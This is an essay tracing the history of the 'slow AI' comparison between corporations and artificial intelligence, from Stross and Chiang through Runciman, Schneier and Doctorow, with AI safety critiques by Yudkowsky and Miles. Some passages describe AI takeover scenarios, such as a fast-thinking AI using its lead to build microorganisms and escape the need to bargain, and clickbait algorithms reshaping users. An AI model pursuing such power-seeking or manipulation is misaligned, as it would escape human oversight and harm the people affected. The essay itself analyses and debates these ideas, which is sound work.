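The phrase therefore dates from 18 December 2017 at the latest, but it could easily be older. By then Stross had published many novels and blog posts and had commented on forums for years, and he may well have used "slow AI" in some of that writing. An earlier use would be relevant only if it described corporations, because "slow AI" can also mean a program that takes a long time to answer or AI that people develop without hurrying.

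Stross's interest in the subject predates 2010, the year he gave. On 28 December 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, were discussing what might hold back a self-improving AI. Stross (2001), in *Re: how shall the singularity take off?*, suggested that they also consider limited companies. He wrote that a company can own property, obey instructions and give instructions to other companies it has shares in, following "pre-wired programming (its charter)". A friend of his set up companies for sale and used what Stross called "robot companies" as their secretaries and treasurers until they were sold. This was all still done with pen and paper, but Stross wondered whether a company's constitution could legally require it to carry out instructions written as source code. He added that he wasn't sure he wanted to share the planet with Microsoft when it "wakes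 up".

Most of the message is about a future in which software runs companies, whereas in Leipzig he said that companies were already AIs. But he had already compared a charter to a program in the message, nine years before "Invaders from Mars". He also wrote there that setting up a British company had required an Act of Parliament until 1947, which was wrong by about a century, though his knowledge of company history had improved by 2017.

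### Boeing without a mind

Stross made the comparison again on 13 December 2019 as the outside speaker at an IT conference on automation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Conference 2019* (2019). In his talk, *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?* (2019), he argued for the claim that companies were AIs, which he had only asserted in Leipzig.

Stross's example was the Boeing 787, an airliner with about six million parts, made by Boeing and a group of suppliers. No engineer could design the whole aircraft alone, but Boeing developed a process for designing, testing, building and maintaining it that doesn't depend on any one person. Stross called this a "Chinese Room", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. To people outside, the room seems to understand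 Chinese, although the person inside doesn't.

Stross then asked where Boeing's mind was, and answered that Boeing didn't have one "as such" but worked as an improvised, rules-based AI system with drives like those of a living thing. He said it grows, looks for income as an animal looks for food, and moves into new environments.

The example supports part of his claim, because Boeing can do something that none of its employees can do alone. That is a good reason to treat the company as more than its chief executive. But Searle's Chinese Room depends on the person inside understanding nothing, and Boeing's engineers understand their own parts of the aircraft very well. Chortly had already objected to the Chinese Room in 2018, when XMLicious used it to defend Stross. Chortly thought corporations do scheme, but mostly because the people in them do.

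Stross also said that companies become more efficient when they replace "fallible and fragile human components" with automated ones. A company that did this thoroughly would no longer be slow and would look much like the self-running companies he imagined in 2001.

In the same talk he again rejected the singularity and described a less dramatic danger than the mob game. He expected people to keep building opaque systems that hide their makers' prejudices and make decisions that are increasingly hard to challenge. He thought the real threat was "computer says no", with no way to appeal. People can face the same problem with companies even when no computer is involved. In the thread about Chiang's essay, a user called limeonaire described asking Adidas what glue it used in its shoes, because of a new allergy to a resin used in making them. The consumer relations department replied that it could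 not "confirm or deny" using the resin and had no access to the information.

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", after a joke about a technology company that proudly builds something a novelist had invented as a warning. According to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he argued that ideas from twentieth-century science fiction, his own field, were leading society somewhere it probably didn't want to go.

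## How did the phrase spread through blogs and the technology press?

Cory Doctorow probably did more than anyone to make the comparison a catchphrase. He wrote for Boing Boing, a popular group blog, and in 2012 he and Stross had published a comic novel about the singularity. In the last two weeks of 2017 he posted about Chiang's essay and then about Stross's speech, and told readers that he, Chiang and Stross all held the same view.

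Others were making the comparison independently that month. On 3 December Common Dreams (2017), a left-wing news site, ran an article by Jeremy Lent, who retold Bostrom's paperclip story and wrote that humans had already created a force of this kind, "the Corporation". Unlike Chiang two weeks later, Lent thought the futurists were right to worry about AI. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about online learning, later found a reprint of Lent's article through the blogger Ton Zijlstra. Downes shared it without mentioning Stross, and suggested that people examine the ethics of companies as strictly as those of AI.

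### The last two weeks of December

Doctorow posted about Chiang's essay on Boing Boing on 18 December, the day it came out. The post's web address ended in "skynet-llc", which combined Skynet, the film AI from his own 2015 essay, with the abbreviation for a limited liability company. Chiang had written about technologists in general, but Doctorow's headline was about Elon Musk and his "repressed terror of runaway corporations". One reader replied that the time to worry about AIs is before they exist, as scientists had done with nuclear weapons. Another answered that AIs already exist, with people instead of processors doing most of the work.

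The blogger Jason Kottke covered the essay in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between "civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies"*. He summarised Chiang as saying that people should "worry less" about superintelligent machines and more about the machines they have already built. He quoted Chiang's line about calling these machines corporations but left out the next sentence, in which Chiang admitted that corporations don't operate autonomously.

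On 20 December Salon reprinted an AlterNet article that kept Chiang's admission but changed the target of his criticism. Salon blamed "predatory capitalism" in the headline, which began *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*. Readers could easily have missed that Chiang wanted companies to practise capitalism differently and didn't want to abolish it.

Stross spoke in Leipzig a week later. Doctorow's post about the speech, *Charlie Stross's CCC talk* (2017), appeared on Boing Boing on 29 December. The headline included "psychotic AIs" and "sociopathic corporations", and the phrase "slow AIs" appeared in the text and in the web address, "llcs-are-slow-ais". (In American law, an LLC is a different kind of business from a corporation.) Doctorow introduced the idea with "Like Ted Chiang and me", although Chiang's argument did not involve slowness.

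Stross didn't plan to post a transcript until he got home on 1 January, and the video was nearly an hour long, so for several days Doctorow's summary was the quickest way to find out what Stross had said. Stross had described corporations in several ways in the speech, and Doctorow picked out the description that people now remember.

### Advertising or deregulation?

Doctorow admired the speech but thought Stross was wrong about what had spoiled the web. Stross blamed the decision to fund it with advertising and, according to Doctorow, thought a web funded by very small payments might have turned out better. On Boing Boing, Doctorow called this "a causality error". He argued that the dotcom boom came just as American governments were removing Depression-era limits on finance, which made technology the first industry to test what happens when people treat a company's growth as the greatest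 virtue. If readers had paid websites directly, he thought, companies would have tried to extract as many small payments as possible, just as they now try to capture attention.

Mobile games are good evidence for Doctorow's argument, because many of them charge players directly, for extra lives or a chance at a rare item, and their designers work very hard to bring about the next purchase. The dates fit his argument less well. Congress ended the best-known Depression-era limit, the separation of ordinary banks from investment banks, in 1999, four years after businesses began to fund the web with advertising. Advertising also explains better than deregulation does why so much of the harm comes from upsetting material, since people will look at it for free but may not pay for it.

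Doctorow also pointed out that users of the early web could defend their attention with tools such as pop-up blockers. He thought Facebook and Google had since become powerful enough to use the law against people who build such tools. This point doesn't depend on the history of banking.

He also seems to have changed his mind about company law. In 2015 he wrote that the law forbids companies from treating people with empathy. But in this post he called the duty to put profit above everything else a "lie", which is close to Lynn Stout's view.

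### January 2018

MetaFilter users began discussing the published speech on 2 January and immediately started rewording it. A user called brewsterkahle liked the idea that corporations are "first generation AI's" and wondered whether armies were another example. Another, called allegedly, wrote of "slow-motion paperclip maximizers" and doubted that companies fit the description. This second user argued that companies have to respond to customers and rivals, while a paperclip maximizer's goal has no connection to anything outside it. But a paperclip maximizer would also have to pay close attention to people, at least until they could no longer stop it.

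The next day the technology publisher O'Reilly recommended the speech. *Four short links* (2018) summarized the speech's message as "don't worry about AI", because corporations are already "the runaway artificial entity with a single goal". The summary was wrong on both points, since Stross had said that real companies have several goals and had ended by warning about what new software might do.

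O'Reilly's version also contains a mistake that a user called "value of information" had already pointed out in the December thread *Corporations are robots, my friend*, which was about Chiang. The user agreed that people are surrounded by powerful non-human agents with their own goals, but saw no reason to conclude that things wouldn't "get worse" if people invented stronger ones.

By the middle of January people had noticed that Stross and Chiang were saying similar things. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, Paul Zrimsek wrote that Stross was using "the same half-baked simile" as Chiang, and jokingly asked whether science-fiction writers had their own JournoList, a private email list on which left-leaning American journalists used to talk to each other. The similarity can be explained without such a list. Stross had come across Chiang's essay while writing his speech, Doctorow had promoted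 both in public, and Stross and Doctorow had each been comparing companies with machines for years.

A commenter called oneMerlin replied that Stross and Doctorow used the simile differently. Stross used the history of corporations as a guide to how AI might develop, not as a way to call the fear of AI absurd or accuse anyone of projection. The comment was more accurate than Doctorow's account, which had credited Stross with the projection argument.

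### Runciman's version reaches The Economist

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, came to the comparison separately. He spoke about corporations at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference in California, in early December 2017, before Chiang's essay appeared. In the London Review of Books the following month, he called corporations "another form of artificial thinking machine", because their decisions can't be reduced to any one person's input. He quoted the 18th-century jurist Edward Thurlow, who said that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned".

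Runciman's example was Uber. People blamed its founder, Travis Kalanick, for the company's behaviour, but Kalanick left and the business carried on. Runciman admitted that he had been using Uber all week, and that it was so efficient he hadn't thought much about the company's reputation.

Runciman's version reached The Economist on 26 November 2018, when Jonnie Penn, a doctoral student studying the history of AI, quoted him in *AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying* (2018). Penn mentioned neither Stross nor Chiang. He also reversed the comparison, arguing that the first AI researchers had modelled their machines on organisations.

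Penn's main evidence was the career of Herbert Simon, a political scientist who became one of the founders of AI. In the 1940s Simon developed a theory of organisations that described everything they do in terms of decisions. In the 1950s he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a think tank supported by the US Air Force, used parts of that theory to write the Logic Theorist, a program that many people regarded as the first working AI. In 1957 Simon said the economist Adam Smith was the real inventor of the digital computer. Penn explains that Smith's writing had inspired a French engineer, Gaspard de Prony, to "manufacture" tables of logarithms, and de Prony's work inspired Charles Babbage to design a calculating machine.

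This is good evidence that ideas about organisations influenced early AI, but it doesn't support the paperclip comparison. Simon coined "satisficing" for accepting a good enough result instead of looking for the best one, and he thought that people in organisations usually decide this way. A machine that decided this way would stop when it had enough paperclips. Penn also claimed that many modern AI systems resemble the unimaginative minds of bureaucracies. But the machine learning of 2018 came mostly from research on artificial neural networks, so its resemblance to a bureaucracy would need an explanation other than the Logic Theorist.

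When a blog about ethics and psychology excerpted the article a month later, the blogger cut nearly all the history and kept Runciman's remarks.

The Economist had already published a more optimistic version of the comparison in a May 2015 editorial. It argued that preparing for AI would be easier than it seems, because humans had long been creating "autonomous entities with superhuman capacities and unaligned interests", by which it meant government bureaucracies. The writer Calum Chace called the claim "outlandish" in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*. Runciman reached almost the opposite conclusion from The Economist, because he thought people had never really learned to control the corporations they built.

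### December 2023

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) applied the idea to states as well as companies. His artificial agents include the United Kingdom and BP. He thinks modern states and corporations resemble robots because people can copy their design from place to place, and because they can work with whatever people they have. He calls the transformation they brought about "the First Singularity". In 2010, Shalizi had made much the same claim about the industrial revolution, but the book's introduction doesn't mention him, Stross or Chiang.

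Runciman was more careful with labels than most of the bloggers. He considered whether the state in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* was a robot, an algorithm or an AI, and decided it was none of them exactly. He settled on "artificial agent", meaning something that can act in the world whether or not it can think. He also worried that states, corporations and AIs might have more in common with each other than with people, and might cooperate without them, which the phrase "slow AI" doesn't express.

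Gideon Lewis-Kraus reviewed Runciman's book for The New Yorker in *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*. Runciman compares the state to a general AI, and Lewis-Kraus suggested that corporations might be compared to "narrow" AI, which does particular tasks. He noted that writers usually compare a new danger with an old one to calm people down, but Runciman had made the old dangers look worse. He also objected that companies used to aim at more than profit, so their present behaviour isn't fixed, and that people can at least appeal to the humans who run a state, whereas a misaligned AI would ignore them. On 7 December a Slashdot post with the same title as the review quoted the part about narrow AI, bringing the review to an audience of programmers.

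Three days earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had published a version with the original wording. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) credited Chiang with the view that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism, then wrote that Stross "takes this one step further" and calls corporations "slow AI". Like O'Reilly, Schneier described corporations as having a single goal, profit.

He distinguished trusting a friend from relying on a service. Companies profit when customers confuse the two, and he expected chatbots to make the confusion worse because they talk like people. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best choice, or because the hotel paid the company that runs the chatbot. He wanted governments to regulate the organisations that control AI. He also proposed that companies holding personal data should have a legal duty to act in people's interests, as doctors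 do, and that public bodies should build their own AI models.

Schneier's proposals depend only on the premise that companies will own the AI and use it for profit, which Travers had argued in 2017. The phrase "slow AI" even complicates his argument, because he wrote that AIs have no agency and that a human is always responsible for what they do. If corporations are AIs, they should have no agency either, and the people inside them would be to blame for what they do, as Krugman thought in 2010.

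### Paperclips and lifeforms

By January 2025 the comparison had reached education research. Mishra credited Stross but preferred "paperclip maximizers" to "slow AIs". He thought that AI's need for data would push schools to collect more of it under the name of "personalized learning". He also said that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 to be first, when nobody was asking for a chatbot.

Mishra's retelling changed one of Stross's examples. Stross had called the company Tesla a battery maximizer, but Mishra wrote that electric vehicles themselves are battery maximizers that serve the interests of battery manufacturers. This loses the point of the example, since Stross was describing the company and a car has no goals.

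Doctorow was still making the comparison in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published in his newsletter Pluralistic, though by then he had dropped the word "slow". The piece followed a debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning. Bengio had argued that AI would soon become superhuman and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare. Doctorow replied that "artificial lifeforms", by which he meant limited liability corporations, had already colonised the planet. He also called them "alien overlords", as Stross had more or less done in 2010.

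Doctorow compared Bengio's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is unfair to Bengio because Pascal's argument is meant to work however unlikely God is, and Doctorow himself described Bengio as "very certain" about what was coming.

Bengio wanted an international group to build open and safe AI as a public good. Doctorow wanted the same kind of effort to replace American technology platforms with open software that anyone can inspect. He suggested doing his project first, and promised that if the "evil god" was still on the horizon afterwards, he would help fight it with the people who had made the first project succeed. Some of the skills would carry over, but the plan makes sense only if there is time to do both projects in that order, and he and Bengio disagreed about whether there is.

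### Why people repeated it

Any explanation of why the idea spread is partly guesswork, but one clue is that most retellings dropped the word "slow" and kept "already". Lent wrote that humans had already created the dangerous force, and O'Reilly wrote that corporations were already the runaway entity. The New Yorker and the Observer columnist John Naughton both put "already" in headlines. In *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, Naughton wrote that people have had superintelligent machines since about 1600: "They're called corporations". Bostrom had specifically denied in 2003 that corporations were superintelligent.

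People seem to have enjoyed the reversal, in which a reader expects a warning about the future and learns that the danger has existed for centuries. It also let critics of technology companies use a fear that some of the companies' own founders had made famous. Such critics were common in late 2017 and 2018. Chiang's main examples were Uber and Facebook, and Stross mentioned Cambridge Analytica less than three months before its use of Facebook data became a worldwide scandal. A Boing Boing reader suggested that corporations might "sound scary enough to do something about" if people called them hive minds.

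The exact phrase probably spread more easily because it is short enough to fit in a web address. It also helped that Doctorow liked the idea and had a large audience. With his support, a duller phrase might have spread nearly as widely.

Old web pages can show when somebody used a phrase and whom they credited, but they reveal little about how many people read them. On MetaFilter, the comment that first called corporations "slow AIs" received 8 "favorites" from other members, while the earlier comment paraphrasing Stross received 67. These counts show which comment members liked more, but not how many people saw either one or repeated it elsewhere. Searching for "slow AI" also misses Lent, Runciman, Penn and Naughton, who made the comparison in other words, as well as anything people said aloud or later deleted.

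The lack of a credit doesn't prove that a writer thought of the idea alone, either. Lent and Runciman wrote before Chiang's essay and Stross's Leipzig speech, so they can't have taken it from those, but they could have read something older. Doctorow took the link between Chiang and Stross for granted, but the blogger Tim Boucher knew the idea as "a good Charles Stross bit" about "slow-motion AIs" and only came across Chiang's essay later.

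## Where do AI safety writers say the comparison fails?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forum comment on the comparison was mainly a complaint about the people who make it. He later examined the comparison itself in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the website Arbital. The article is undated, but *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* places the site's writing on AI in about 2015 to 2017. Arbital closed in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, so Yudkowsky very probably wrote the article before Stross's speech in Leipzig. He was answering people who call corporations superintelligences, and the slowness of corporations is only one of his points.

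Yudkowsky asked which of the abilities that could make an AI dangerous companies share. Simply because they consist of people, companies have many of them, such as making plans, understanding the wider world and deceiving people by predicting how they will react. A single person can do all this too, so he wanted to know what companies do better.

### Airliners and Go

Yudkowsky thought companies do much better than individuals only on work that can be divided among many people. His example, like one that Stross used later, was a Boeing airliner, since one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear. Choosing a move in the board game Go can't be divided that way. Yudkowsky imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, before programs could beat the best professionals. He expected it to lose to the world champion, because it could pick its strongest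 player but the other employees would add little. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against a crowd of internet users who voted on their moves.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". A company that wanted to do great harm could put an enormous amount of labour into it, but its plan would therefore be only about as clever as one clever person's, and its opponents would have clever people too.

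AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists ways in which groups outperform their individual members without dividing up the work, such as catching one another's mistakes and averaging guesses to cancel out random errors. If a hundred people independently guess next year's biscuit sales, and each is typically off by 20 percent in a random direction, the average will typically be off by about 2 percent.

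That is a real advantage, and good strategy depends partly on such forecasts, but few companies make much use of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. He suspected that the results embarrass overconfident managers. He also noted that a company's share price often drops after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors can see a mistake the company missed.

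### Rivals, governments and prison

Yudkowsky's argument that a company is constrained by its surroundings is harder to answer. Every large company has to deal with rivals of its own size, governments with authority over it, the public, and trading partners it depends on, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. A company planning something terrible would have to hide it from many people who could understand the plan and respond in time.

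A machine that thought much faster might not have this problem. Yudkowsky imagined an AI project with a two-month lead over its nearest rival. If its AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, it does about 167 years' worth of thinking before the rival catches up. He suggested that the AI might use that time to design its own microorganisms or tiny machines, and then no longer need to bargain with anyone. This depends on how much an AI gains from extra thinking, which he left open.

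But limits on companies work only as well as they are enforced. In Leipzig, Stross gave examples of regulators captured by an industry and courts that took years to catch up with Uber. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to the researcher Katja Grace's use of companies in an argument about AI risk, points out that governments would never let a company keep nuclear weapons, and that some companies plausibly would keep them if they could. If so, the fact that no company has destroyed a city is evidence more of government control than of how companies would behave without it.

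Managers also have something to lose personally. Yudkowsky gave the example of a company having a rival's chief executive assassinated. If the murder were worth $1 billion to the company, and the manager who could arrange it owned 0.1 percent of the shares, he would gain $1 million but risk life in prison. He would probably refuse, even if he had no conscience. A paperclip maximizer doesn't depend on helpers with separate interests. Yudkowsky added that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might object to being turned into paperclips.

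This works well against murder but much less well against harm that is legal, gradual or hard to trace to anyone. Yudkowsky accepted that tobacco companies had acted "psychopathically" towards the outside world, and their managers could sell cigarettes without risking prison. Personal risk also doesn't help when nobody intends the harm, as when Pellow, the imaginary biscuit company, put grease into the river.

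### The best of a thousand ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made a similar case to a general audience in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the same range of mental work as a person. Miles agreed that SpaceX is superintelligent at designing rockets, since no single engineer could match it. But a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense, so he asked which abilities grow when people work together.

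Specialisation makes a group's abilities broader. One engineer understands engines and another aerodynamics, and together they can build something that neither could build alone, although neither gets better at their own subject. A strategy is harder to divide up, but the group can ask everyone to suggest one and choose the best. Miles simulated how much this helps. He gave one person's ideas an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120.

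Miles reported that the best idea from a hundred people scored about 125 on average, and the best from a thousand about 135. Those figures are too low for the standard deviation of 20 he described, and would fit one of about 10. With a standard deviation of 20, the best idea averages about 131 for ten people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. His conclusion still holds, because each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before (31 points, then 19, then 15). He left the result for seven billion people, which is about 228, as an exercise.

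He thought even this model overestimated companies, partly because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variance in quality comes from things they all share, such as training and market reports, the best of a thousand ideas averages only 146. The model may also underestimate companies, because it uses a bell curve, on which extremely good ideas are very rare. If a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one, as seems to be true of new products, a company gains far more by collecting many ideas.

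The people in charge also have to recognise the best idea when they hear it. Miles's example was move 37 by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An expert watching took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be the key to winning. Miles argued that a company of human players would never have made the move, because even if someone had suggested it, the decision-makers would have turned it down.

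Companies can sometimes get around this by testing ideas that nobody understands. An online shop can show two designs to two groups of customers and keep the one that sells more, without knowing why it works. Miles answered that some tests are very expensive. He could tell a rocket design was bad by watching the rocket explode, but not by looking at the blueprints. Testing therefore helps a company with decisions that are cheap to test and made over and over, such as what to put at the top of a news feed. It helps much less with a plan the company can try only once, such as a plan to seize power.

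### Why a company can't hire speed

Miles distinguished throughput, the amount of work a system does in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Posting someone a hard disk full of data has high throughput, but the first file takes days to arrive. A company can likewise do a lot of work but is slow to finish any one piece of it. Miles thought this slowness was a big part of why people can control companies, since even governments are sometimes quick enough to deal with them.

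A company with a thousand employees can read 10,000 letters, at an hour each, in ten hours, while one person would need 10,000 hours. But if the company needs a plan with forty steps, and each step takes an hour of thought and depends on the result of the step before, a thousand people need forty hours, the same as one person. They could each work on a separate plan, and the company could then choose the best of the thousand. On Miles's scale that plan would score about 165 instead of 100, but it would still take forty hours.

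By comparison, a program that is no cleverer than an average employee but thinks a thousand times as fast finishes a plan in 2.4 minutes. In 24 minutes it can make ten plans, the best of which will score about 131. In the full forty hours it can make a thousand and do as well as the entire company. This assumes that its plans differ from each other as much as different people's do, which may be generous, since a program could keep repeating the same mistake. The program can give up some of its speed to get a better plan, but the company can't use its extra staff to finish a plan sooner.

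AISafety.info distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, using terms from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does but much faster, a quality superintelligence thinks better, and a collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. Companies come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than any existing group. As for quality, the article argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

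A commenter on the article's LessWrong version objected that ten thousand physicists, if organised cleverly enough, might imitate a single mind with more depth or even more speed than any of them has. More depth seems possible in principle, since a brain does things that none of its cells can do, but nobody has shown how to organise people in that way. More speed is harder to believe. A good manager might cut the plan from forty steps to thirty, but each step would still take someone an hour.

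### When the company includes its computers

To keep things simple, Miles assumed that companies don't use AI. This leaves out a lot, because AlphaGo itself belonged to Google, which had bought its developer, DeepMind, two years before the program played move 37.

Sebastian Benthall had made this part of the argument some years earlier in his LessWrong post about intelligence explosions in organisations. He counted an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. He wrote that many organisations are better than any individual at the things their goals require, and that they keep improving by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. He didn't dispute the logic of the usual argument about AI risk, but he thought it already applied to organisations and that people should worry about them more.

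Benthall had discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser didn't think organisations were versatile enough to count, because they usually aren't the best at tasks such as composing music or proving theorems. He added that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall answered that composing music matters only to an organisation that needs music, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. One argument in the comments was that an organisation that suddenly needed a good flute player would hire one.

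Benthall's critics made stronger arguments when they asked how far this improvement goes. One cited research by the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleague Luis Bettencourt, who studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as companies grow. Benthall reasonably asked what profit per employee had to do with power. If a company with ten times the staff makes eight times the profit, each employee brings in less, but the company has far more money to spend. Another critic made the better objection that if organisations could easily make themselves much more powerful, they would have done it already. Yudkowsky's example for Horgan used a number k, the size of each improvement relative to the one before, and one commenter thought a company was very unlikely to get k above 1.

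On Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison fails because human brains do almost all of a company's thinking, and the company can't redesign them. Companies that try to improve their thinking tend to end up with more bureaucracy and internal rules, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking.

This explanation gets weaker as software does more of a company's thinking, because the company can improve its software. To that extent Benthall was right, and Miles's simplifying assumption hides the most important case. But a company that improved itself explosively by improving its software would be an example of what worries Yudkowsky. Benthall gave a good reason to care about which organisations build AI and what they want from it, but not a reason to worry less about the singularity.

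### Three directors and a money pump

Yudkowsky also doubted that companies maximize anything. Mathematical results called coherence theorems show that an agent will behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score if its choices never undermine one another in particular ways, but companies don't meet the theorems' conditions.

Suppose Pellow's three directors have to choose a palm oil supplier from Ash, Birch and Cole. One director ranks them in that order, another prefers Birch, then Cole, then Ash, and the third prefers Cole, then Ash, then Birch. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are not, because two of the three directors prefer Ash to Birch, two prefer Birch to Cole, and two prefer Cole to Ash. If Pellow currently buys from Cole, a broker who charges $1,000 for each change could get a majority to vote for a switch to Birch, then to Ash, and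 then back to Cole. Pellow would end up with the supplier it started with and $3,000 less. Economists call this a money pump.

A real board would probably notice before the broker got rich, but the example shows why it can be impossible to name one thing a company is maximizing. One forum commenter thought large corporations almost never really try to maximize shareholder value, because they settle for results that are good enough and their managers have interests of their own. Yudkowsky observed that companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes as if their executives were lazy. Their employees will do only so much to save them.

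This is a serious problem for the claim that a company is a maximizer in Bostrom's sense, but less of a problem for the milder claim that companies pursue goals and hurt people in the process. Yudkowsky acknowledged that individual humans don't meet the conditions of the theorems either. Humans with muddled goals have still done a great deal of harm, and so did BP on the Deepwater Horizon.

### Which uses of the phrase suffer

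These objections weaken the claim that corporations are superintelligences, which John Naughton made almost in those words. They also weaken any attempt to reassure people about AI on the grounds that they have lived with companies for centuries. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "precedented therefore harmless", and Garrett Lisi and The Economist's 2015 editorial both relied on something like it. Because a company's staff think no faster than its regulators do, the fact that people have learned to live with companies is poor evidence about a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

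Yudkowsky also objected to people who call corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. He called this derailing. The criticism fits Chiang's essay fairly well, and Alexander made a similar complaint in his reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex. It doesn't fit everyone who calls a company an AI, though, because someone who is worried about Facebook can write about Facebook without taking a position on superintelligence.

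Most of these objections concern how clever, fast or united companies are, so they do much less to weaken the claim that companies are powerful and misaligned. Even the argument about rivals and governments is about what holds companies back, and has little bearing on whether their goals are good. Miles did not reach the question of whether companies are misaligned in his video, and promised to cover it in another. People who call companies "slow AI" have already accepted the objection about speed, unlike those who call them "superintelligence".

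## When has the phrase warned about AI, and when about firms?

People who agree that corporations resemble AIs can still disagree about which to worry about. Writers have drawn four lessons from the comparison, and several writers have drawn two of them.

Some people use the phrase to argue that firms are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Yudkowsky called this derailing, and Chiang's 2017 essay is the best-known example. Leggett made an academic version of the argument in *Feeding the Beast*, a poster for a 2021 conference on AI and ethics. Researchers who worry about superintelligence assume it is still some years away, and Leggett replied that corporate capitalism may already be one.

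Other writers use firms as a model for AI. A company is an artificial agent that people can study today, so its behaviour may show what a machine with a badly chosen goal would do. Stross tried this in the last part of his Leipzig speech. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also did this when he compared the fossil fuel industry to an AI system in a Financial Times column, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

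Some writers have also used the comparison with firms to reassure people about AI. Garrett Lisi argued in 2015 that people have lived with powerful, selfish corporations for centuries and have mostly gained from them, so perhaps they can live with AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a more careful argument from the same fact in 2022.

The remaining view is that firms and AI are a joint danger, because companies will build the machines and the machines will make companies harder to control. Mike Travers held this view in 2017. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argued that developing AI is itself a way for corporations to assert authority over society, and Chiang came close to this view in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version.

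| Date | Text | Main lesson | Second lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2011 | *The UFAI among us* | Firms are a model for AI | |
| 2013 | Maly, on Quiet Babylon | Firms are the real danger | |
| 2015 | Lisi, on Edge | Firms are reassuring | Firms are a model for AI |
| July 2015 | Doctorow, *Skynet Ascendant* | Firms are the real danger | |
| July 2017 | Travers, *AI and Capitalism* | One joint danger | Firms are the real danger |
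| 3 Dec 2017 | Lent, on Common Dreams | One joint danger | Firms are a model for AI |
| 18 Dec 2017 | Chiang, BuzzFeed News | Firms are the real danger | |
| 27 Dec 2017 | Stross, Leipzig speech | Firms are a model for AI | One joint danger |
| about 2019 | Russell, in the NZ Herald | Firms are a model for AI | Firms are a danger too |
| 2022 | Grace | Firms are reassuring | |
| 2023 | Chiang, The New Yorker | One joint danger | Firms are the real danger |
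| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | One joint danger | |
| 2026 | Doctorow, Pluralistic | Firms are the real danger | |

Some of these texts fit their rows loosely. Maly thought capitalism had gone feral, but he didn't call the fear of AI foolish. Lent thought corporations and AI were dangers of the same kind, but he didn't argue that either would make the other worse. He also compared the inventors of the first corporations with software engineers. He wrote on Common Dreams that the inventors meant well and only wanted to limit what investors could lose on risky voyages to Asia.

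All four lessons were in circulation by December 2017, when the words "slow AIs" first appear, and none has replaced the others. Doctorow was still treating AI as a distraction in 2026, eleven years after *Skynet Ascendant*. Miles remarked in 2018 that people who use the comparison divide along political lines, which would help explain why opposite lessons have lasted together.

The emphasis has changed. Up to 2018, the most widely read versions were essays that used firms to respond to a fear of AI. Since then, researchers have more often used firms to explain what AI might do, or asked what will happen once firms run on AI. The table lists well-known texts rather than a random sample, so we can't tell from it how large the change was.

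### Russell's machine with human parts

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticized how his own field defines success. Researchers give a machine an objective and call the machine intelligent if it achieves that objective. This works unless the objective leaves out something people care about.

Russell's early example is software that companies already use. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are designed to maximize clicks. They can do this by showing people things they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Users with extreme views are easier to predict, so an algorithm that learns from clicks may push people towards extremes, although nobody intended this. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That may overstate the algorithm's role, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles Stross's point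 about advertising.

In the Financial Times column, Russell went further and applied the idea to a whole industry. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system", he told the columnist John Thornhill. He said people had given it the fixed objective of maximizing profit, and "it has won". He described the industry as a machine with human components, which had outwitted everyone else because it is a sort of superintelligent entity.

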